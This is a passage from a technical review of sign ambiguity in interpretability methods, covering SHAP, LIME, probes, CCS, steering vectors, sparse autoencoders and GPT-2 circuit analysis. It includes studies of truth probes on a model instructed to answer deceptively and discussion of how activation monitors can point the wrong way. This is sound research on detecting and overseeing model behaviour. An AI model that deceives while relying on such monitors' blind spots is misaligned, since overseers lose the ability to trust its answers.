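| Renting | 0.63 |
| Loan amount | 0.59 |
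| Income | 0.53 |

The lowest possible value is 0.5, unless some scores are exactly zero. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 54 times on average, so income did no better than chance. When the researchers made small changes to the inputs, income also had the largest effect on the prediction. They conclude that its direction is "near-random across applicants", and warn against general statements about whether income raises or lowers risk.

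But a perfectly consistent effect could also produce a figure of 0.53. In the earlier example, every extra dollar of income lowered the risk by the same amount, yet the SHAP values were split evenly between positive and negative. Applicants with below-average incomes got positive values and the rest got negative ones. The measure therefore can't distinguish an effect that changes direction from a constant one measured against an average.

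*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* reports a similar effect in a network trained on simulated data. One variable had a slope close to 1 in every case, but its contributions shifted down when the baseline changed from zero to the variable's average.

Some of the variation in the credit model may still be real. Pratama and Tseng suggest that income raises the predicted risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. To test this, they could group applicants by loan size and check in each group whether higher incomes go with lower SHAP values.

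The same distinction casts doubt on averaging SHAP and LIME scores. For the applicant in the example who earns $40,000, the SHAP value for income is positive because a low income has raised the risk. LIME's coefficient would be negative because a higher income would lower the risk. Both signs are correct, but the average of the two scores is neither a contribution nor a slope, and its sign depends on how the analyst scales them. In the credit study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three.

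### How often methods agree on the sign

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 19 counted opposite signs on an important feature as a disagreement. One data scientist described a loan denial where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the decision and another showed it counting against.

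To measure this, Krishna and colleagues take the k features with the largest absolute scores from each method and define

sign agreement = (features in both lists with the same sign) / k

Sign agreement mixes disagreement about which features are listed with disagreement about their signs. Two top-three lists score 2/3 if they share only two features and agree on both signs, or if they share all three and disagree on one sign. Sign agreement can't exceed feature agreement, which counts shared features regardless of sign. Dividing sign agreement by feature agreement gives the fraction of shared features whose signs match.

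This calculation is possible for images. Krishna and colleagues used LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features, to explain a standard network's predictions on 1,449 photographs. The features were image regions, not single pixels. Feature agreement was 0.9535 and sign agreement was 0.9218, so the two methods gave the same sign to about 97% of the regions that both rated as important.

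The results for text look much worse but are less informative about signs. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the top 11 words from each method on 7,600 sentences. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words had both the same sign and the same position in the ranking. The share with the same position, regardless of sign, was about as low, so most of the disagreement was probably over rank.

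On tabular data, the most useful evidence is which methods agreed with each other. Krishna and colleagues trained models to reproduce the risk scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so much of the conflict may come from comparing different quantities. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* reaches the same conclusion after repeating the COMPAS comparison.

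Many practitioners have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had faced such conflicts at work how they resolved them. Half relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and another 36% had no clear answer.

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead. They trained neural networks both to be accurate and to have gradients that match their integrated gradients. This improved all six of Krishna and colleagues' measures, including sign agreement, but reduced accuracy somewhat. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the training to make the networks more nearly linear, which would bring slopes and contributions closer together. This may be useful when building a new model, but it can't resolve a conflict between explanations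 of an existing one. Two methods can also agree on a sign that is wrong for the question being asked.

### A theorem about contributions

An applicant who reads that income lowered the predicted risk might assume that earning more would lower it further. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for sufficiently flexible models, using SHAP or integrated gradients to check this assumption isn't guaranteed to work better than guessing.

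The theorem considers someone who sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. They can use any rule they like, including one that involves chance. Call a the probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and b the probability of answering "lower" when that is correct, each for whichever model makes the rule perform worst. Tossing a coin gives a = b = 0.5. Always answering "raise" gives a = 1 and b = 0. The theorem states that for every rule

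a + b ≤ 1

so no rule based on the attribution can beat the coin in the worst case.

The result depends on conditions about the attribution method, the data and the model:

- The method must be complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between the present output and the average output at the baseline.
- It must also be linear. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function.
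- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The set of possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the present input and follow straight lines further away. Neural networks with rectified linear units can do this.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous features and expect the same argument to work for discrete ones with enough possible values. For SHAP, they cover the common version that fills in absent features regardless of the values of the others, and leave the version that accounts for relationships between features to future work.

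The proof works because a contribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the current input. Suppose a model has one feature, with a current value of 5 and a baseline of 0. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0. The three models in the table are linear between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature from 5 |
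|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +2 | Raises output |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +2 | Lowers output |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | Raises output |

Models A and B have the same attribution and respond in opposite ways. Models A and C are identical between 4 and 6, but their attributions have opposite signs. Adjusting the lines outside that range can give a model any attribution without changing how it behaves near 5. The argument extends to models with many features because linearity lets the proof handle one feature at a time.

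Other researchers sometimes misdescribe the theorem. Caraker and colleagues, for instance, summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Despite the theorem, the attribution in all three models correctly gives the difference from the baseline.

### Does the worst case happen in practice?

We can infer little about typical models from a limit on worst-case performance, and training might rarely produce anything like model B. So Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x. They drew a from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and explained the output at x = 1. With a baseline where x averages 0 and xⁿ averages between 0.5 and 1, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time, but less than half.

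For example, if n = 2 and x² averages 0.6 at the baseline, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is the case for about 30% of random values of a.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the true direction, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and compared the network's average output on each side. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

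Part of this poor performance may come from how the test used the attributions. It predicted that raising a feature would raise the output whenever the attribution was above some threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its baseline. In the earlier income example, the applicant on $40,000 has a SHAP value of +4, so with a threshold of zero this rule would wrongly predict that a higher income raises the risk. Dividing this value by the income's difference from the baseline gives the correct slope, +4 / −20 = −0.2 points per $1,000.

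The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation, since they were generally worse when the baseline was each feature's average than when it was the minimum. No value can be below the minimum, so the sign needs no correction with that baseline. The theorem applies to every rule, so it still rules out any guarantee for the corrected score. But the correction should help a good deal in a nearly linear model.

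### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk, a user can raise the income, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Because this is an intervention, it needs no baseline, and the sign of the difference shows whether the predicted risk rose or fell.

One extra run answers the question for a change of one size. To find out what happens over a whole range, the analyst has to run the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues work out the cost for a related question, whether the model responds to a feature at all. Suppose the slope never exceeds L, and that somewhere within a distance δ the output changes by at least ε. After n runs at random points, the chance of detecting a response is

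1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the response, and five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together. For 10 features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a chance above 90%. That may be acceptable for a small credit model, but it would take a lot of compute for a large network.

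Pratama and Tseng's audit did not include such a test for the applicant in their example. It compared phi-2's text with the attributions, not with the credit model's behaviour, so it shows that the text contradicted the attributions but not how a higher income would have affected the applicant's score.

The dataset includes both income and the loan's share of income, so the analyst would have to change both for that test to show whether earning more would help the applicant. If the applicant earned $115,000 instead of $92,000, the loan's share would fall from 1.0 to 0.8. Changing only the income column would describe an impossible applicant, and the predicted risk might move in a different direction than if both changed. SHAP has the same problem when it substitutes other people's incomes but leaves the share unchanged.

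## Probes that find an axis but not which end is which

Unlike the inputs of a credit model, the activations of a language model have no names, so researchers often use a linear probe to find where the model represents a property, such as whether a request is harmful. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Labelled examples show which end of that direction corresponds to harmful requests, but not how moving the activations along it affects the model's answers. Some methods find the direction without labels, in which case the researcher doesn't even know which end corresponds to harmful requests.

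### Removing a property that a probe can read

Suppose two language models represent harmfulness in the same way, but one refuses harmful requests and the other refuses harmless ones. A probe for harmfulness would be equally accurate on both models, because it uses only their activations, not their responses.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, gives three reasons why an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may detect something that correlates with the target property, later layers may not use what it detects, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

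In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, to test whether the model used it. For each of several grammatical properties, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could do much better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

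| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
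| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control, so parts of speech clearly mattered. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because BERT has only 768 dimensions at this point, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage as removing the information about relations.

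Word accuracy started so high in this test because the words were visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.19%. The random controls scored 57.46% and 57.27%, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it guesses a hidden word.

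A fall in accuracy is an unsigned score. It shows that BERT uses part-of-speech information, but not which words that information makes more or less likely.

More recent results are mixed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes removing a direction associated with abandoning an answer from each of three models. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although even the lower score was significantly better than chance. Removing the direction that scored 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, both steering and erasure indicated that models use a direction that predicts whether their answers are correct.

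### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched without labels for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They did this because human evaluators may miss a model's errors, so training on human judgments could reproduce those errors.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's activations for both, then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and the average "No" activations from each "No" version. This removes much of the difference caused by the words themselves. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of

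L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero.

Neither term specifies which answer is correct. Replacing every p with 1 − p changes the first term to [(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]², which has the same value. The second term becomes min(1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². If p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1, the replacement only swaps them, so this term is also unchanged.

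| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The same probe reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probabilities add up to 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The same probe reversed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the last two rows, the reversal changes the loss only because the second term favours probabilities that add up to less than 1, which has nothing to do with the truth. Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ also reverses the answer, but it leaves the loss unchanged whatever they add up to.

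After training, someone therefore has to decide which end means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both labellings and kept the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. A probe that scores 71.2% under one labelling scores 28.8% under the other. Keeping the higher accuracy also slightly inflates the score of a useless probe, so random guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52% instead of 50%.

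They also describe a way to identify the true end without labels, at least in principle. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement and joining them with "or" a true one. Running the probe on the combined statements would then show which end is which, provided that the model can evaluate them and that the direction tracks truth.

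With the better labelling, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On UnifiedQA, adding wrong answers to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but it did not lower the accuracy of CCS, which went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

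The direction may still represent something other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No", and relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. If that difference is something else, choosing the better end won't fix the probe.

### Reading vectors from principal components

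Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations for each question and found the first principal component of the differences. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS. Researchers call such a direction a reading vector when they use an activation's position along it to monitor a property.

As in CCS, the software can return a vector pointing either way along the axis, and a monitor built on the wrong one would flag true statements as false.

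If a researcher uses labels to put the true statement first in every pair, four differences might be 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9. Their average, +2, shows which end is true. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, leaving 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. This removes the sign and most of the evidence for the direction, and the component with the largest remaining variance may have nothing to do with truth. Shuffling the order within pairs keeps that evidence, but the researcher must then use the labels to orient the result. Using the average difference itself is simpler and keeps the sign.

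### A negative weight on a positively associated activation

Training a probe with labels establishes which end of its axis is which, but the signs of its individual weights can still be misleading. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so their weights are +1 and −1, equal in size even though the second sensor records none of the signal.

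*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still have to use age to identify unusual readings. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

A small change to the sensor example reverses a sign. Suppose two activations in a language model respond to both the harmfulness and the length of a request, which are uncorrelated:

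x₁ = harm + length

x₂ = 0.5 × harm + length

A probe can recover harmfulness exactly as 2x₁ − 2x₂, because the lengths cancel. The weight on x₂ is negative even though x₂ is higher on average for harmful requests, so someone who read the weight as an association would get its sign wrong. The weight is correct as a slope of the probe, since raising x₂ alone would lower the output.

Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts a probe's weights w into what they call an activation pattern:

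a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations and ŝ is the probe's output. The pattern shows how each activation varies with that output. If harm has a variance of 1 and length a variance of 4, the calculation is

a₁ = 5 × 2 − 4.5 × 2 = +1

a₂ = 4.5 × 2 − 4.25 × 2 = +0.5

Both signs now match the associations. In the original sensor example, the heartbeat sensor would have a pattern value of zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also derives a value of zero for a suppressor in a related classification problem.

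With two groups, such as harmful and harmless requests, a pattern fitted directly to the labels reduces to the difference between the groups' average activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) tested this direction on image networks. The researchers inserted artificial concepts into photographs, such as a timestamp on a picture of a skin lesion, and compared activations with and without the concept to find the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than a standard classifier's weights, but the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

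The best direction therefore depends on its purpose. Classifier weights suit a monitor that only has to detect a property, while the pattern is better for finding out what changes when the property is present. Pahde and colleagues also used both to make networks rely less on unwanted concepts. In one network that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma, retraining with the pattern cut the share of attribution on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, while four kinds of classifier weights cut it only to between 0.54 and 0.60. None of the methods made much difference on another network. This retraining penalises the square of the slope along the direction, so it needs the correct axis but not the correct end.

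### Counting signs and discarding size

Pahde and colleagues also examined TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which discards size and keeps the sign. A concept activation vector h points from activations without a concept towards activations with it. For each example x, TCAV multiplies this vector by the gradient of the class score f with respect to the activations a:

sensitivity(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · h

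TCAV measures the slope of the class score in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of examples with the concept for which this slope is positive. A score above 0.5 means the concept usually supports the class, and a score below 0.5 means it usually counts against the class.

| Slopes for ten examples | TCAV score | Average slope |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 for all ten | 1.0 | +0.01 |
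| +5 for all ten | 1.0 | +5 |
| +0.01 for nine, −5 for one | 0.9 | −0.49 |
| +5 for five, −5 for five | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two rows get the same score even though one effect is 500 times larger. In the third row, the score suggests strong support for the class, but the average slope is negative. A score of 0.5 can mean either that the concept barely matters or that it has large effects in both directions.

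Counting signs also magnifies small errors in the concept's direction. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which a linear model ignores the concept, so the true slope is zero. Because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, an estimated direction that leans slightly to one side makes every slope positive and the TCAV score 1, and one that leans to the other side makes the score 0. Using the pattern as the direction gave the correct slope of zero, while using classifier weights gave a slope that depended on unrelated variation in the data.

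In a more realistic test, Pahde and colleagues used synthetic pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wing, identified each species. The networks had to rely on that part, so its score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern directions produced the most extreme score possible on all three networks, while classifier weights did so on only one. The results were summarised as the absolute distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would have counted as just as good as a score of 1. The maps of individual pictures do show the sign. For pictures where the wing identified the species, classifier weights on one network gave a negative total, wrongly suggesting that the wing counted against the correct species.

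### Features that cannot be negative

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and in its usual form it avoids the ambiguity of principal components. It approximates an activation vector as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is the strength of that feature. Most designs require strengths to be zero or positive. If d points towards formal language, the autoencoder can't represent informal language as a negative amount of d, so it has to learn another feature pointing roughly the opposite way.

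This splits a single axis into two features that an analyst may not recognise as a pair. It also makes a zero ambiguous. A formality feature with a strength of 0 could mean the text is neutral or very informal.

*AbsTopK* (2025) introduces a two-sided version that keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values and their signs. One feature can then represent a concept when it is positive and the opposite concept when it is negative. In tests on four language models, this version outperformed two standard one-sided designs on a set of seven probing and steering tasks. It also did about as well as the difference in means, which needs labels, and sometimes better.

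*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found that AbsTopK reconstructed activations less accurately than its one-sided counterpart, on both a small language model and an image model. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict with the earlier, more favourable comparison.

Two-sided features also have the sign ambiguity of principal components. Since a feature's activation f times its direction d equals (−f) × (−d), training can put either concept at the positive end, and the analyst still has to test which end raises a given output.

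In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show how features with opposite effects can complicate such a test. They used one-sided features to study a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

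Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

Almost all of these changes were in the same direction. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features had therefore been pushing the model towards "True" whether or not that was correct, and removing them did not make it more accurate.

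Both rankings used absolute values, so they could not separate features that favoured "True" from those that favoured "False". The number of changed answers peaked when Tiwari and colleagues removed about 96 features, then fell as they removed more, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and removing them partly cancelled the effect. Signed rankings could have separated the two groups.

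### Steering that moves behaviour the wrong way

You can test a direction's sign more directly by adding the direction to a model's activations and measuring how the model's answers change. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran this test on 40 datasets, covering behaviours such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction. Each question had two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. They averaged the difference in activations between the two answers to get a steering vector, the same difference in means that did well in Pahde and colleagues' tests.

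For new questions, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. At each strength, they measured the model's preference for the answer showing the behaviour:

m = logit(answer with the behaviour) − logit(answer without it)

A logit is the model's raw score for an answer before it is converted to a probability. A straight line was fitted to m against steering strength. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it makes the behaviour less likely.

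Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Averaging over a dataset can hide this. If 55 questions have a slope of +2 and 45 have a slope of −1, the average is still +0.65.

Some of the reversals came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the behaviour appeared equally often under option A and option B, and equally often as "Yes" and "No", but the effect of steering still often depended on which option or word represented the behaviour. They suspect that the vectors captured these incidental features along with the behaviour, or sometimes instead of it.

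An average difference between activations can hide disagreement among individual examples, just as an average slope can. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes checking how well the individual differences agree in direction and how clearly the two groups of activations separate.

A steering test may also fail because the added vector is too small. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations had no consistent effect at strengths up to 8.6% of their typical size. Steering every example the same way can also hide an effect if examples respond in opposite directions. The paper therefore includes a version of the test that chooses the sign for each example from the correct answer, which a deployed monitor would not know.

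### SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured the size and direction of influence separately. They trained probes to predict whether a film review was positive from sparse autoencoder features in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP to explain the probes, then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how this affected its likelihood of predicting "wonderful" rather than "awful".

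The main test increased each of 116 features in turn and compared the effects with each feature's average SHAP value. It used two correlations, one with absolute values and one with signed values.

| Score | Probe | Correlation of sizes | Correlation with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP | Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Probe weight | Linear | 0.096 | 0.410 |

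The average SHAP values gave some indication of which features had large effects, but they didn't reliably indicate the direction of those effects. Neither of the signed correlations for SHAP was statistically significant. The linear probe's weights gave some indication of direction, but they didn't reliably indicate which features had large effects.

This doesn't necessarily mean that individual SHAP values have the wrong signs. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is

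weight × (average in the explained reviews − average in the background reviews)

Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both sets of reviews at random from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of +2 and averages 0.30 in the explained reviews, a background average of 0.32 gives a score of −0.04, while one of 0.28 gives +0.04. The credit example had the same problem, with positive and negative SHAP values for income cancelling out. The weight's sign stays the same because the weight is a slope, which doesn't depend on the background.

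A second test compared SHAP values for individual sentences with the effect of setting each feature to zero. Across 100 sentences, counting only active features, the signed correlation averaged 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. Average SHAP values for the same features gave −0.311 and −0.438. Using SHAP values for individual sentences therefore improved agreement on direction, but the agreement was still weak.

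Part of the remaining disagreement may come from explaining the linear probe but intervening on GPT-2. The probe was correct about 76% of the time, and it may have used features that GPT-2 itself does not use when choosing between the two words.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which way the sentiment should move. When they added a positive or negative clause to 100 neutral sentences, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features that had changed, with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the one emotional word from each of 100 sentences, the AUC was 0.520, barely better than chance. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions usually did affect the model. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads its effect across many features, each changing too little to detect. Ablating features in the shortened sentence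 can't measure the effect of those the deletion switched off, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A researcher would have to restore those features and run the model again.

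## Components that work against the answer in language-model circuits

A circuit is the subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. Researchers look for circuits by removing or patching parts and measuring how the output changes. Some of the parts they find lower the score of the right answer. How researchers measure the change determines whether they keep those parts in the circuit, and whether readers can tell if a part raises or lowers the score.

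### Two heads that lowered the right name

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) worked out how it does this, measuring performance by the logit difference, here the raw score for "Mary" minus the raw score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of them.

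GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current position. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads made much difference. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer number, then the head number) sharply lowered the logit difference, because these "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. These two heads also attend to names in the sentence, but they lower the scores of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the penalty when it is wrong.

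The final circuit had 26 heads, including the two negative ones, and its logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's. A simpler circuit without the negative heads or any backups came closer, within 0.1. But the simpler circuit matched the model much less well when the researchers removed further heads from both, so the closer logit difference alone doesn't show that the negative heads are dispensable.

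The signs of these effects also depended on the rest of the network. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads took over the copying, the negative heads pushed less strongly against the right name, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise the logit difference.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained what head 10.7 does in general. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. If they predict "love" again after "All's fair in love and", for example, this leaves more probability for "war". In the task with two names, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared already, so the head suppresses it in the same way, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

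The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, attending to an item puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. When McDougall and colleagues disabled everything the head does except copy suppression, the model's output on ordinary web text moved 23.1% as far as when they removed the head's direct effect entirely. They therefore attribute 76.9% of the head's effect to copy suppression. The head improves the model's predictions on such text overall, and is "negative" only relative to a task where the repeated word is the right answer.

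Copy suppression also partly explains why removing the name movers causes only a 5% drop. Without them, fewer components predict "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the network's compensation for this loss to the two negative heads. Judging the name movers by the 5% drop would therefore badly underestimate their contribution.

### Two ways to measure a change in output

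The logit difference has a sign because it compares a right answer with a wrong one. Many searches instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole probability distribution over next words before and after a change:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(word) × ln[P(word) / Q(word)]

Here P is the original distribution and Q is the altered one. The result is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, whichever way the probabilities moved.

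Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 40% and "John" 10%, and a researcher removes one of three heads. The logit difference is the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities.

| Head removed | "Mary" | "John" | Other words | Logit difference | Change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.39 | | 0 |
| A, which favours "Mary" over "John" | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.41 | −0.98 | 0.05 |
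| B, which favours "John" over "Mary" | 46.6% | 3.4% | 50% | 2.62 | +1.23 | 0.05 |
| C, which favours both names equally | 28% | 7% | 65% | 1.39 | 0 | 0.05 |

All three heads get the same KL divergence. The logit difference shows that A helps and B hinders, but it misses C, which matters for predicting a name at all. (Patching a reward model, which outputs a single score, gives a signed change directly.)

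ACDC, an automated search introduced by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, has the same blind spots. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. If removing a connection increases the KL divergence from the original model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC discards that connection permanently.

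Conmy and colleagues also tried the logit difference as the objective. On the task with two names, those runs never recovered the negative heads. This is expected when the search is set up to keep the score high, because removing head B raises the score. With KL divergence, the search recovered the negative heads, but only at very small thresholds. A small threshold also keeps many other connections, and the finished circuit doesn't show which parts work against the answer. To find out, someone has to measure each remaining part's effect on the logit difference.

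KL scores can also be negative, which is always an error. Most connections matter so little that their true KL divergence is close to zero, and rounding error can exceed it. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked the scores from a standard circuit-finding library at its default precision in three GPT-2 settings. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or more than 10% off.

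| Task and model | Connections scored | Wrong | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | 19.3% | 1,449 |
| Later year, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | 45.8% | 3,271 |
| Two names, GPT-2 medium | 29,999 | 58.8% | 4,401 |

Those minus signs are numerical noise and don't show that a component works against the answer. The errors mattered little at this precision because they affected tiny scores and left the top 1,000 connections unchanged. At half precision, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections in GPT-2 medium were correct. Computing the divergence directly from the logits fixed nearly all of the errors.

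### Edge attribution patching

Testing every connection separately is slow, since even GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 of them. Edge attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a different name. For a connection (or edge) from part u to part v, the score is

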